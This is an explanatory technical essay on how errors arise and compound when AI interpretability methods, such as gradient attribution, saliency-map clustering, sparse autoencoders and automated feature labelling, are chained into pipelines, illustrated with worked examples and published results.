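# How errors accumulate when AI interpretability methods are chained together

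## What an interpretability pipeline is and how errors enter it

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A network computes with millions or billions of numbers that nobody set by hand, and researchers have built many methods for turning parts of that computation into something a person can read. Few of these methods give a full explanation on their own. For example, one method may find tens of thousands of unnamed patterns in a language model, and a second method then has to name them. An interpretability pipeline is two or more explanation methods run in sequence, where each method after the first takes the previous one's output as its input. Each method is a stage, with its own input, output and errors.

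People want the last stage to produce a faithful explanation, meaning one that closely matches what the model computes. But each stage works mostly on the previous stage's output, so an early mistake can reach the final explanation with nothing to flag it.

An interpretability pipeline usually produces a series of explanations of one model. Explaining a series of models is a different problem. For example, a lender may feed another firm's credit score into its own model, and a regulator may ask which facts about the applicant influenced the final decision. A single attribution method can trace the decision back through both models.

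### The building blocks

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer uses in its own computation. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one such list for every token. The model's two main kinds of component are attention, which moves information from one token position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position separately.

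Gradient attribution uses derivatives of the model's output to score inputs (pixels, tokens or table columns) or internal components. A common form multiplies a component's activation *m* by the derivative of the output *y* with respect to it, *m* · ∂*y*/∂*m*. This product is exactly what the component adds to the output in a purely linear model, but it is an estimate in a real network, where the derivative describes the model's behaviour only near the current input. A saliency map, often called a heatmap, shows these scores over an input. Layer-wise relevance propagation is a closely related method that distributes the output backwards through the layers while keeping the total constant, so the input scores add up to the output.

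A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions, called features, that approximates each of a model's activations by combining a few of them. The usual kind, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), turns an activation *x* into feature values *f* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then rebuilds the activation as *x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>. Training penalises both the gap between *x* and *x̂* and the use of many features at once. The gap that remains after training is the reconstruction error. A transcoder has much the same form, but it is trained to predict a layer's output from its input.

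A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, fit a linear boundary between the activations of images with a suspected shortcut, such as a bold watermark, and those of images without it. The direction perpendicular to the boundary then represents the watermark. A probe that works shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

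A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers think carries out one behaviour. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a part of the model's computation graph that leaves out computations irrelevant to the output of interest. Relevance comes in degrees, so someone has to choose a cut-off.

Dictionaries are too large for people to read through, so labelling is automated. A language model called the explainer receives passages on which a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature. A scorer, usually also a language model, uses the description to predict where the feature is active, and the description gets a high score if the predictions are good.

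### Three pipelines

Researchers have joined these methods in many ways. The table sets out three.

| Pipeline | Input | Stage | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering pipeline | Images and a trained classifier | Relevance propagation | One saliency map per image |
| | Saliency maps | Clustering | Groups of similar maps |
| | Groups of maps | Inspection by a person or a language model | A description of each group |
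| Circuit pipeline | Activations from a large body of text | Transcoder training | Features and a replacement model |
| | Features active on one prompt | Attribution | An attribution graph |
| | Attribution graph | Labelling and grouping | A graph with named parts |
| | Named graph | Writing | An account of the mechanism |
| Probe pipeline | Activations | Sparse dictionary | Feature values |
| | Feature values and known answers | Probe training | A prediction for each text and a weight for each feature |

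Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced the clustering pipeline, which they called spectral relevance analysis. They computed saliency maps for a classifier's horse pictures and grouped similar maps together. One group centred on a horse and rider, and another on the wooden hurdles of a riding course. In the other two, the high scores fell on a source tag that appeared in many of the horse photographs. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies the same sequence to brain scans. Shrinking the maps before clustering, which was already part of the original method, and averaging them within each cluster afterwards can both remove detail.

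More recent versions replace the person at the end with a model. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, cluster the high-scoring regions within a single image, ask a vision-language model whether each region belongs to the object, and use a second model call to reduce the answer to yes or no. These answers become a mask for retraining the classifier, so a bad saliency map can alter the model it was supposed to explain. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of one family of saliency maps, observes that a map's role as evidence changes once it becomes part of a larger system.

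The circuit pipeline is the running example from here on. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed it at the AI company Anthropic. Their paper, *Circuit Tracing*, lists four steps: decomposing the model into components, describing the components, characterising their interactions, and validating the results. They decompose a language model by training transcoders and substituting them for its MLP layers. The resulting replacement model uses readable features in place of unreadable neurons.

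The interactions come from an attribution graph, which maps how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output on one prompt. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has the weight *A* = *a<sub>s</sub>w<sub>s→t</sub>*, the activation of *s* times the strength of its connection to *t* on that prompt. To make these contributions add up exactly, Ameisen and colleagues hold the model's attention patterns fixed and add error nodes, which contain whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct. They then prune the graph to the parts that most influence the output.

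Analysts write many of the labels with the graph already in front of them, although many accounts of the method put description first. They look at the passages on which a feature is active, the tokens it promotes and its neighbours in the graph, and they group features with similar roles. For the sum 36 + 59, the resulting account is roughly that one path works out the last digit, other paths estimate the size of the answer, and together they give 95. Analysts then test the account on the original model. The interventions by Ameisen and colleagues support the outline of this account better than its details. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which fits the account because the rough size stayed the same and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, where the same reasoning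 would suggest 92.

Arora and colleagues have automated most of this sequence, starting from the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. An algorithm clusters the neurons, an explainer describes each cluster, and another language model condenses the descriptions.

The probe pipeline is shorter. A dictionary converts activations into feature values, and a probe learns to predict some property from them, such as whether a text asks for medical advice. This pipeline is appealing because its probes are easier to interpret. A probe on raw activations spreads its weights over thousands of unnamed numbers, while a probe on features may rely on a handful that have labels. However, the probe can use only what the dictionary captured. If the information about the property lies in the reconstruction error, the probe fails, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the information is absent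 from the model.

### What a later stage does to an error

Every stage adds its own errors through approximation, limited data or the choice of settings. It may also pass on, enlarge, hide or correct errors already in its input.

Delzer and Bender give an example of an error passed from one step to the next. They ran the clustering pipeline on tissue slides from two hospitals, looking for a difference in colour that the classifier could exploit. A few slides had a black bar across them, and the clusters formed around the bar. The clusters reflect a real feature of the slides, but anyone who uses them as colour labels will mislabel the slides. On the datasets where clustering did produce usable labels, methods for repairing the classifier usually did worse with those labels than with the true ones. The exceptions may be due to chance, because most of the validation sets had only two examples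 from each rare group.

Errors grow inside the replacement model. When Ameisen and colleagues run it without error nodes, each transcoder receives slightly wrong results from the transcoders before it. These inputs differ from anything in its training data, and the errors compound from layer to layer. The largest version for their small test model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. Error nodes correct the output exactly, but only for the one prompt the graph describes. This correction can also hide a fault, because two systems may have identical activations on one prompt and still respond differently to a small change.

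Scores can also hide errors. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that an explanation can score low either because the feature has no coherent meaning or because the explainer missed the meaning. In their case study, three interpretability researchers traced most failures to the dictionary, but a rule based on scores alone classed 58% of the incoherent features as well explained. That percentage is uncertain because the comparison used 233 features, many of them hard cases, and one author assigned the reference labels with the help of a language model. It is still plausible that an explainer can produce a reasonable-sounding description of noise and that a scorer can use it to do better than chance.

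Sometimes an error is detected but attributed to the wrong stage of the pipeline. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a manual review of 100 explanations that an automatic judge had scored zero. The reviewers attributed only about a quarter of these scores to plain mistakes by the explainer, and the largest share to poor reference labels from an earlier labelling pipeline. The review covered only explanations that scored zero, so we can't tell from it how many wrong explanations scored well.

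Correcting an error requires information that the faulty output lacks. Ameisen and colleagues labelled their arithmetic features from ordinary text passages and mislabelled a feature for "6 + 9" as "the sum ends in 5". They found the mistake when they plotted each feature over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Few subjects can be checked this completely, and the researchers expect labels for something like refusals to be worse. Comparing many outputs can also reveal an error. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that people who inspected saliency maps one at a time missed that a classifier recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the picture. The clustering stage exposed this by comparing many maps at once.

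### The product rule

The simplest model of accumulated error treats each stage as either right or wrong. If each of *k* stages is right with probability *p*, and the stages fail independently, then the probability that all of them are right is

*P* = *p<sup>k</sup>*.

If five stages are each correct 90% of the time, the probability that all five are correct is therefore 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.59. If the stages differ in accuracy, the probability is the product of their individual accuracies.

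The most important assumption is that the stages fail independently, and it is doubtful because a strange prompt may make the transcoder, the graph and the explainer all fail. If we know only that each of the five stages is right 90% of the time, the chance that all are right could be anywhere from 50%, if no two ever fail on the same case, to 90%, if they always fail on the same cases. Without assuming independence, the overall probability is the chance that the first stage is right, times the chance that the second is right given that the first was, and so on. Some published tests come close to measuring these conditional probabilities. For example, Arora and colleagues tested their explainer on groups of neurons that people had selected by hand, which shows how well it describes good groups but not how it handles bad ones.

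The model also assumes that each stage is either right or wrong, but a saliency map or a label is usually partly right, and researchers report its quality as a correlation or an error size, which can't be multiplied as a probability. Finally, *P* is the probability that every stage is right, which is not quite the probability that the final explanation is right. A later stage may correct an earlier one, or a wrong label may not matter because its feature is not part of the final explanation. The product rule is therefore a warning about long chains. Estimating the total error requires an uncertainty budget, which combines the size of each error with its influence on the result.

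### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Random error varies from run to run and averages out. An explainer that samples its wording will describe the same feature slightly differently each time, and the average of *n* independent runs has a random error smaller by a factor of √*n*. Systematic error repeats in every run, so averaging doesn't remove it. The fixed attention patterns in the circuit pipeline are a clear source of systematic error. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model answered a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. Their graph linked the answer B to a feature that is active on the tokens following "(B)" in the question, but it omitted how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that step runs through attention. Repeating the analysis would omit the same step each time.

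Whether an error is random or systematic depends on what the researcher repeats. Dictionaries trained from different random starting points contain somewhat different features, and this variation is random across many dictionaries. But most projects train one dictionary and build everything on it, so its peculiarities recur in every graph and label and are systematic for that project.

Measurement theory makes a related distinction between reliability, which means getting the same answer again, and validity, which means getting the right answer. Repetition is enough to test reliability, but testing validity requires a reference from outside the pipeline, and the features of a sparse dictionary have no such reference. Kim and colleagues use agreement among three explainers as a substitute, and concede that the three may agree because they share a bias. Delzer and Bender could test validity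 directly because they knew which images contained the shortcut.

### How little has been measured end to end

Few studies follow an error from the first stage of a pipeline to the last. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (2025) examines how uncertainty in the data or the model's parameters carries over into an explanation, and finds that common methods often fail to propagate it reliably, but that explanation is a single stage. Arora and colleagues automate a whole pipeline and evaluate each step with its own measure. They also show that the whole pipeline recovers a circuit already known from earlier work, and that changing the activations of the clusters it finds changes the model's behaviour. These checks are sensible, but they don't measure the total error. Ameisen and colleagues list better automatic evaluation of "the entire pipeline" as a subject for future research. For now, anyone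 who wants to estimate the total error has to combine studies of one or two stages, most of which used different models and different measures of success.

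## Gradient attribution as a first stage

Gradient attribution is a popular first stage because it takes little compute, scoring every input with one backward pass through a network. Its formulas are also short enough that people can work out by hand how they fail, which is rarely possible for the later stages of a pipeline.

### Three formulas

Let *F*(*x*) be a model's output for an image, text or table row *x*, which consists of the inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>n</sub>*. The plain gradient gives input *i* the score

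∂*F*/∂*x<sub>i</sub>*,

which is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes. Gradient times input multiplies the rate by the input's value,

*x<sub>i</sub>* · ∂*F*/∂*x<sub>i</sub>*,

and so turns it into an amount. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes that in ReLU networks relevance propagation gives the same scores as gradient times input, unless someone modifies it to keep the calculation numerically stable.

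Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also needs a baseline *x*′, a reference input such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to *x*:

IG<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) = (*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x*′<sub>*i*</sub>) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x<sub>i</sub>* dα.

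The scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness. In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path.

### Four failures in small functions

Saturation is the best-known failure. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with *F*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though raising *x* from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives the correct score of 2 × ½ = 1, because the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Similarly, if a watermark has already pushed a classifier's confidence close to its maximum, the gradient at the watermark may be almost 0.

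The path method is less reliable than this example suggests, and *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) treats saturation along the path as a separate problem. If *x* = 100 in the same function, the exact score is still 1, but 20 evenly spaced points at 5, 10, 15 and so on all lie on the flat part, where the gradient is 0, so the estimated score is 0.

The second failure is an abrupt change in gradient. The function *G*(*x*) = |*x* − 1| is a ReLU network with two units. Its output is 0.001 at both *x* = 0.999 and *x* = 1.001, but its gradient is −1 at the first and +1 at the second, so two nearly identical inputs receive opposite scores. Depth makes this worse. According to *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), the correlation between gradients at different inputs falls as 1/2<sup>*L*</sup> in a plain ReLU network with *L* layers, which is about a thousandth for ten layers. That analysis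 assumes random weights, so trained networks may be smoother.

Integrated gradients scores also depend on the baseline. Take *M*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) = min(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) at the point (1, 3), where the output is 1. From the baseline (0, 0), the first input is smaller all along the path, and the scores are 1 and 0. From the baseline (3, 0), the scores are −0.8 and 1.8. The output is 0 at both baselines, so both pairs correctly add up to 1, but the first input appears to be the whole cause of the output with one baseline and to oppose it with the other. With images, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, even if the classifier relies heavily on that pixel, because *x<sub>i</sub>* − *x*′<sub>*i*</sub> is zero.

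The last failure comes from how the data are encoded. Suppose a model computes 3*x* from a pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Someone then stores pixels on a scale from −1 to 0 and adds 3 to the model's output to compensate. The two models make the same prediction for every image, but some of their scores differ:

| Quantity for a mid-grey pixel | Original model | Shifted model |
|---|---|---|
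| Stored value | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Output | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Plain gradient | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of black | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested saliency methods on a classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST. They made a second version of the network for images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, adjusting the first layer to cancel the change. Plain gradients produced identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input, relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a zero baseline did not. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also gave identical maps under this uniform shift. But when they added a chequered pattern to every image and cancelled it in the first layer, the pattern appeared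 in the saliency map.

The difference between the two integrated gradients maps is defensible, because zero means black on the first scale and white on the second, so each map measures the image against a different baseline. But a later stage usually receives only the map, not the baseline. On the shifted scale, the white strokes of a digit have the value zero, so gradient times input gives them no score and assigns all of it to the background. A program that clusters these maps would therefore group digits by their backgrounds.

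Averaging doesn't remove this error, because the error is systematic. SmoothGrad, a popular add-on, averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, and Kindermans and colleagues found that it fails the shift test whenever the underlying method does. The averaged map also looks cleaner, which makes the error harder to suspect.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no complete and linear attribution method can avoid the problem in these examples. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients is both complete and linear, as is SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs.

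An attribution score alone doesn't show whether a small increase in the input will raise or lower the output. For example, suppose *f*(*x*) = *x*/2, while *g*(*x*) equals 2*x* up to *x* = 1 and 3 − *x* after that. Both functions are 0 at the baseline *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 2, so a method that satisfies completeness gives *x* a score of 1 for both. Yet a small increase in *x* from 2 raises *f* and lowers *g*.

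The theorem generalises this to any two behaviours near *x* that a user might want to tell apart. Take any rule that decides between them from the score. Its sensitivity is its chance of detecting one behaviour, and its specificity is its chance of correctly reporting the other, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

and a coin flip does equally well. The proof needs only two conditions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the class of models must be flexible enough to bend outside that neighbourhood, as ordinary neural networks are.

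The theorem doesn't rule out reliable attribution in every case. The plain gradient isn't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably detects whether an output responds to a sufficiently small change in an input. Linear models aren't a problem either. Running the model many times on altered inputs also works. For a ten-pixel watermark and a model whose output changes smoothly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases where the model relies on the watermark, with no false alarms.

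The largest gap is that the theorem concerns the worst model in a class, which training may not produce. To test trained models, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attribution scores to predict which way an input should move and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. I put less weight on the image result because these tests changed single pixels by at most 10% of their range, whereas people read saliency maps by region.

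A later experiment seems to contradict the first half of this. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, built models as sums of known parts, so that each part's true contribution was available for comparison. On three real tables, SHAP's error was at most 0.003 on a scale where 0 means that the scores point in exactly the right direction. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one example, had errors between 0.06 and 0.95. (They didn't test gradient methods, and every method they tested got worse as more inputs interacted.)

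The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. SHAP can accurately measure how much an input contributed relative to a baseline without indicating what would happen if the input changed. In a pipeline, the measurand (the quantity a measurement is meant to determine) can change between stages without anyone noticing. The second stage then makes a large error even though the numbers it receives are accurate.

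### How often the methods disagree

Anyone using gradient attribution has to choose among several formulas. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six methods on two tabular datasets, a set of news articles and a set of photographs. They measured how many of the top-scoring inputs two methods shared, whether these had the same rank and sign, and how well the full rankings matched.

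For text, most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank less than 10% of the time among the top 11 words. For photographs, the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001. LIME and a version of SHAP, which scored whole regions of the picture, had a correlation of 0.90. Coarser maps may therefore pass on less disagreement, although the two pairs differed in method as well as in whether they scored pixels or regions.

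Some of the agreement means little. For one table with seven columns, the researchers compared the top five, but two random choices of five columns out of seven share 71% on average. On the tables, the gradient methods also fell into two families. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but pairs from different families disagreed. These families follow from the formulas. SmoothGrad averages plain gradients, while the other two methods multiply a gradient by the input or by its distance from the baseline. A researcher therefore learns very little by checking one method against another from the same family.

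When attribution methods disagree, there is usually no ground truth to show which is right. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because the experimental tests they could think of could not separate faults in the attribution method from faults in the model or the altered test images. In a survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of practitioners' responses to such disagreements were either an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing what to do. Once a team chooses a method, any error in it becomes systematic across the whole project, as it does with a single dictionary.

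### Noise that does not shrink

The failures so far concern a single, exact input. Real inputs contain noise, and anyone using the scores in a later stage needs to know how much of it reaches them. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer measured this in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*. They trained two small networks, one to classify MNIST digits and one to predict cars' fuel consumption from the nine columns of the Auto MPG table. They explained both with the three formulas above, guided backpropagation (a gradient variant that also discards negative signals during the backward pass) and occlusion, which covers part of the input and records how the output changes.

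They estimated the uncertainty of each explanation *e* in two ways. The Monte Carlo estimate is direct: add random noise many times, recompute the explanation each time and measure the spread. The first-order estimate assumes that the explanation responds to small noise in a straight line. If every input has independent noise with standard deviation σ, then

Var(*e*) ≈ σ² *JJ*<sup>T</sup>,

where *J* contains the derivative of each score with respect to each input. To get one number, they added up the variances of all the scores and divided by the number of scores and by the squared length of the noise-free explanation. They varied σ from 0.000001 to 0.5 and averaged over ten examples from each dataset. In a second experiment they put the noise in the weights of the network's last layer instead.

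| Outcome | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| The two estimates agree | Noise in the weights: all five methods, both datasets |
| | Noise in the inputs: occlusion on both datasets; gradient times input and integrated gradients on Auto MPG |
| Both estimates are zero for small noise | Noise in the inputs: plain gradient and guided backpropagation on Auto MPG |
| Monte Carlo uncertainty stops shrinking | Noise in the inputs: all four gradient methods on MNIST |

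The agreement for noisy weights is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the last layer is linear, most of these scores are linear in its weights, and a first-order estimate of a linear function is exact. Noise in earlier layers would have been a harder test.

Zero uncertainty in an attribution score doesn't show that the explanation is good. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece, and noise that keeps the input within a piece doesn't change it. The saturated function above has a gradient of 0 at *x* = 2 that stays 0 under any small disturbance, so the score is stable but misses the input's effect entirely.

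The plateau is the most troublesome outcome. As σ falls from 0.1 to 0.000001, the first-order variance falls by a factor of ten billion, but the measured variance levelled off and stayed high even at the smallest noise. The plateau disappeared when Chiaburu and colleagues removed the ReLU from the classifier, so they attribute it to the ReLU. The absolute-value function from earlier shows how this can happen. At exactly *x* = 1, any noise pushes *x* to the left or the right, and the gradient becomes −1 or +1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1 however small σ is. Perhaps the large areas of identical black pixels in MNIST leave many units just at their thresholds, but the experiment didn't test this.

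Because of the plateau, better data won't give later stages better maps. Two copies of a picture that look identical to a person may get noticeably different saliency maps, which a clustering program may put in different groups. The first-order formula predicts almost no uncertainty at the noise levels where most of it remains, so anyone who uses the formula in an uncertainty budget should first check it by Monte Carlo on the same model. Averaging over noisy copies would reduce this error, because it is random, but the result would describe the model's average behaviour around the picture, not at the picture itself. Both networks were small, so the size of the plateau in larger ones remains an open question.

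### Clustering the maps

The clustering pipeline (spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy) gives an idea of what happens to such errors next. Its second stage starts by measuring how similar each pair of maps *h<sub>i</sub>* and *h<sub>j</sub>* is. A common choice is

*s<sub>ij</sub>* = exp(−‖*h<sub>i</sub>* − *h<sub>j</sub>*‖² / 2*w*²),

where *w* sets how fast the similarity falls with distance. Pairs that aren't near neighbours get a similarity of zero. The similarities define a graph, and the eigenvectors of a matrix computed from it give each map a short list of coordinates. An ordinary clustering algorithm then groups the maps by their coordinates.

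Random errors in the maps partly cancel in this calculation. If each of *d* pixel scores has independent noise with standard deviation τ, the noise adds 2*d*τ² on average to every squared distance, which hardly affects which maps are closest to each other. The harm comes from variation around this average, which has a standard deviation of about τ²√(8*d*). For a map with 784 pixels and τ = 0.1, the average addition is about 15.7 and the variation about 0.8. A small mark that changes the scores of 20 pixels by 0.2 each also adds 0.8, so the noise could easily hide it. Shrinking the maps first reduces the noise but also removes detail.

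Adding more maps doesn't correct systematic errors. If saturation removes a watermark from every map, the clusters can't reveal it. Clustering also requires choosing the number of clusters, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) calls a critical decision. Even perfect maps would not determine this number. A large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests one, and *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* uses this rule for brain scans.

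Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the evidence from the clusters by editing images and testing the classifier on them directly. When they cut the source tag out of horse photographs, the classifier became much less confident, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from car to horse. A faulty map could not have produced these results. Such edits can expose a shortcut that the maps wrongly indicated, but not one that they failed to show, because nobody would think to edit it out.

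Delzer and Bender's comparison of true labels with SpRAy labels also allows an estimate of how much label errors reduce the benefit of later repair. SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions of their datasets. On those five, using the true labels raised accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points across four repair methods, while using the SpRAy labels raised it by 7.8. Accuracy here is the average over groups of images with and without the shortcut. Label errors therefore removed about a quarter of the improvement.

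Some cases were worse than the average. One classifier sorted ovarian follicles by maturity and partly relied on their size. A repair method that raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with true labels lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy labels. The losses are probably larger in ordinary use, because the researchers knew which shortcut to look for and tuned the clustering until it appeared. Their design also can't separate errors in the maps from errors added by the clustering. That would require clustering maps that are known to be correct.

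### From scores to sentences

A language model can also write up the attribution scores as text. Given the scores for a refused loan, it might write that the application failed mainly because of a low credit score and that a higher one would help. The first claim restates the attribution scores, but the second is a prediction about how the lender's model would treat a different application, which is not what those scores measure.

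The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies directly to this step when the scores come from SHAP or integrated gradients. It covers every rule for drawing conclusions from the scores, including randomized rules, so it applies to a language model that sees only the scores. If the language model receives a score of 1 for both *f* and *g*, it has no basis for giving different advice about them, and advice to raise *x* is wrong for one of them. People also draw conclusions that the scores don't support. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

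In practice the language model also receives the names of the inputs, so it can draw on general knowledge that lenders generally prefer high credit scores. Its advice will then often be correct, but based on that knowledge rather than on the model under study. If that model has learned something strange, such as penalising high credit scores in one region, sensible-sounding advice could hide it, and a reader with the same expectations would have no reason to object. This is a serious weakness because the method's main purpose is to expose strange behaviour.

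Prose also leaves out what a score is measured against. An attribution score is always relative to something, such as a baseline applicant, which a phrase like "because of the credit score" omits. A sentence also has to name one cause first, even when two scores are nearly tied and another attribution method would reverse their order.

A researcher could measure these errors by training models with known behavior, some of it deliberately odd, and counting the false claims in the text about each model. If the researcher then shuffled the attribution scores among the input names, the claims that changed would be the ones that came from the scores, and the rest would come from what the language model already associates with those inputs. A more practical safeguard is to let the language model rerun the lender's model with a higher credit score before it writes that a higher score would help.

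## Sparse dictionaries as a first stage

Gradient attribution scores inputs that people can see, such as pixels and words. A sparse dictionary creates its own units, and every later stage scores, connects or labels them. The circuit pipeline uses transcoders as its dictionary, but most of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### How a dictionary selects features

An SAE's encoder turns an activation *x* into feature values *f*, and its decoder turns these into *x̂*, an approximation of *x*. The encoder uses a selection rule, such as ReLU, to set most of the features' raw scores to zero.

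Training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*),

where *S* is a penalty on active features and λ is its weight. Older SAEs use ReLU as the selection rule and the sum of the feature values as the penalty. TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and needs no penalty. JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, and it penalises the number of active features.

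Researchers often report the reconstruction error as the fraction of variance unexplained,

FVU = E‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / E‖*x* − *x̄*‖²,

where E is an average over many tokens and *x̄* is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

Larger dictionaries reduce the error only slowly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes on one layer of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Increasing the number of features 64-fold, from 768 to 49,152, cut the squared error by 56%.

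### What the dictionary leaves out

The FVU weights errors in all directions equally, but errors in some directions change the model's output more than others. In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, the reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. For the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

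Later work suggests that this apparent peculiarity of SAEs came from too lenient a comparison. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) report in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that in two follow-up studies the gap disappeared when the comparison error pointed along the difference between two real activations. A random direction in a space of several hundred dimensions probably has little effect on the model, whereas real activations differ in ways that affect it. SAE error is therefore about as harmful as other realistic errors of its size, but estimating its effect by adding random noise gives too low a figure.

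The error is also largely systematic. Engels and colleagues tested how well a linear formula could predict an SAE's error from its input activation, using published dictionaries for the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Depending on the dictionary, the formula explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error and usually 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared size. Large and small dictionaries also did badly on the same tokens.

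Some of the predictable part of the error probably consists of features that a larger dictionary would learn. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active features was fixed. A better search for which features to activate cut the total error by 3% to 5% but barely reduced the unpredictable part. The unpredictable part also affects the model's predictions, because adding either part back to the reconstruction improved them roughly in proportion to that part's size.

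An error node can hold the missing part but doesn't make it interpretable, and leaving it out loses information. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) inserts an SAE into PatchCore, an image anomaly detector. Averaged over 40 categories, the chance that PatchCore gave an anomalous image a higher score than a normal one fell from 0.872 to 0.837 when it received only the SAE's reconstruction. Guessing would score 0.5, so the omission removed about a tenth of PatchCore's advantage over guessing.

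A low FVU can also hide a large omission. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a handful of enormous values that occur in many language models and draw attention to certain tokens. These values can be so large that a single direction, the first principal component or PC1, accounts for up to 99.9% of the variance. If PC1's share of the variance is *w*, then

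FVU = *w* · FVU<sub>PC1</sub> + (1 − *w*) · FVU<sub>rest</sub>.

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, and the second is small because 1 − *w* is tiny. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

This affects some published dictionaries more than others. For the typical dictionary in Qwen Scope, the FVU outside PC1 was 99 times the total FVU, but for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope the two were within about 5% of each other. The Qwen gap nearly closed in the early and middle layers tested when Delisle and Tan dropped the most extreme 0.8% of activations, much as Qwen Scope's developers had done during training.

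### Features at the wrong level of detail

A dictionary can rebuild activations well from features that don't match the concepts the model uses. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. Leask and colleagues give the example of a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, which became three features in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII characters. All three may be accurate, but a later stage that ranks features one at a time receives three modest contributions instead of one large one.

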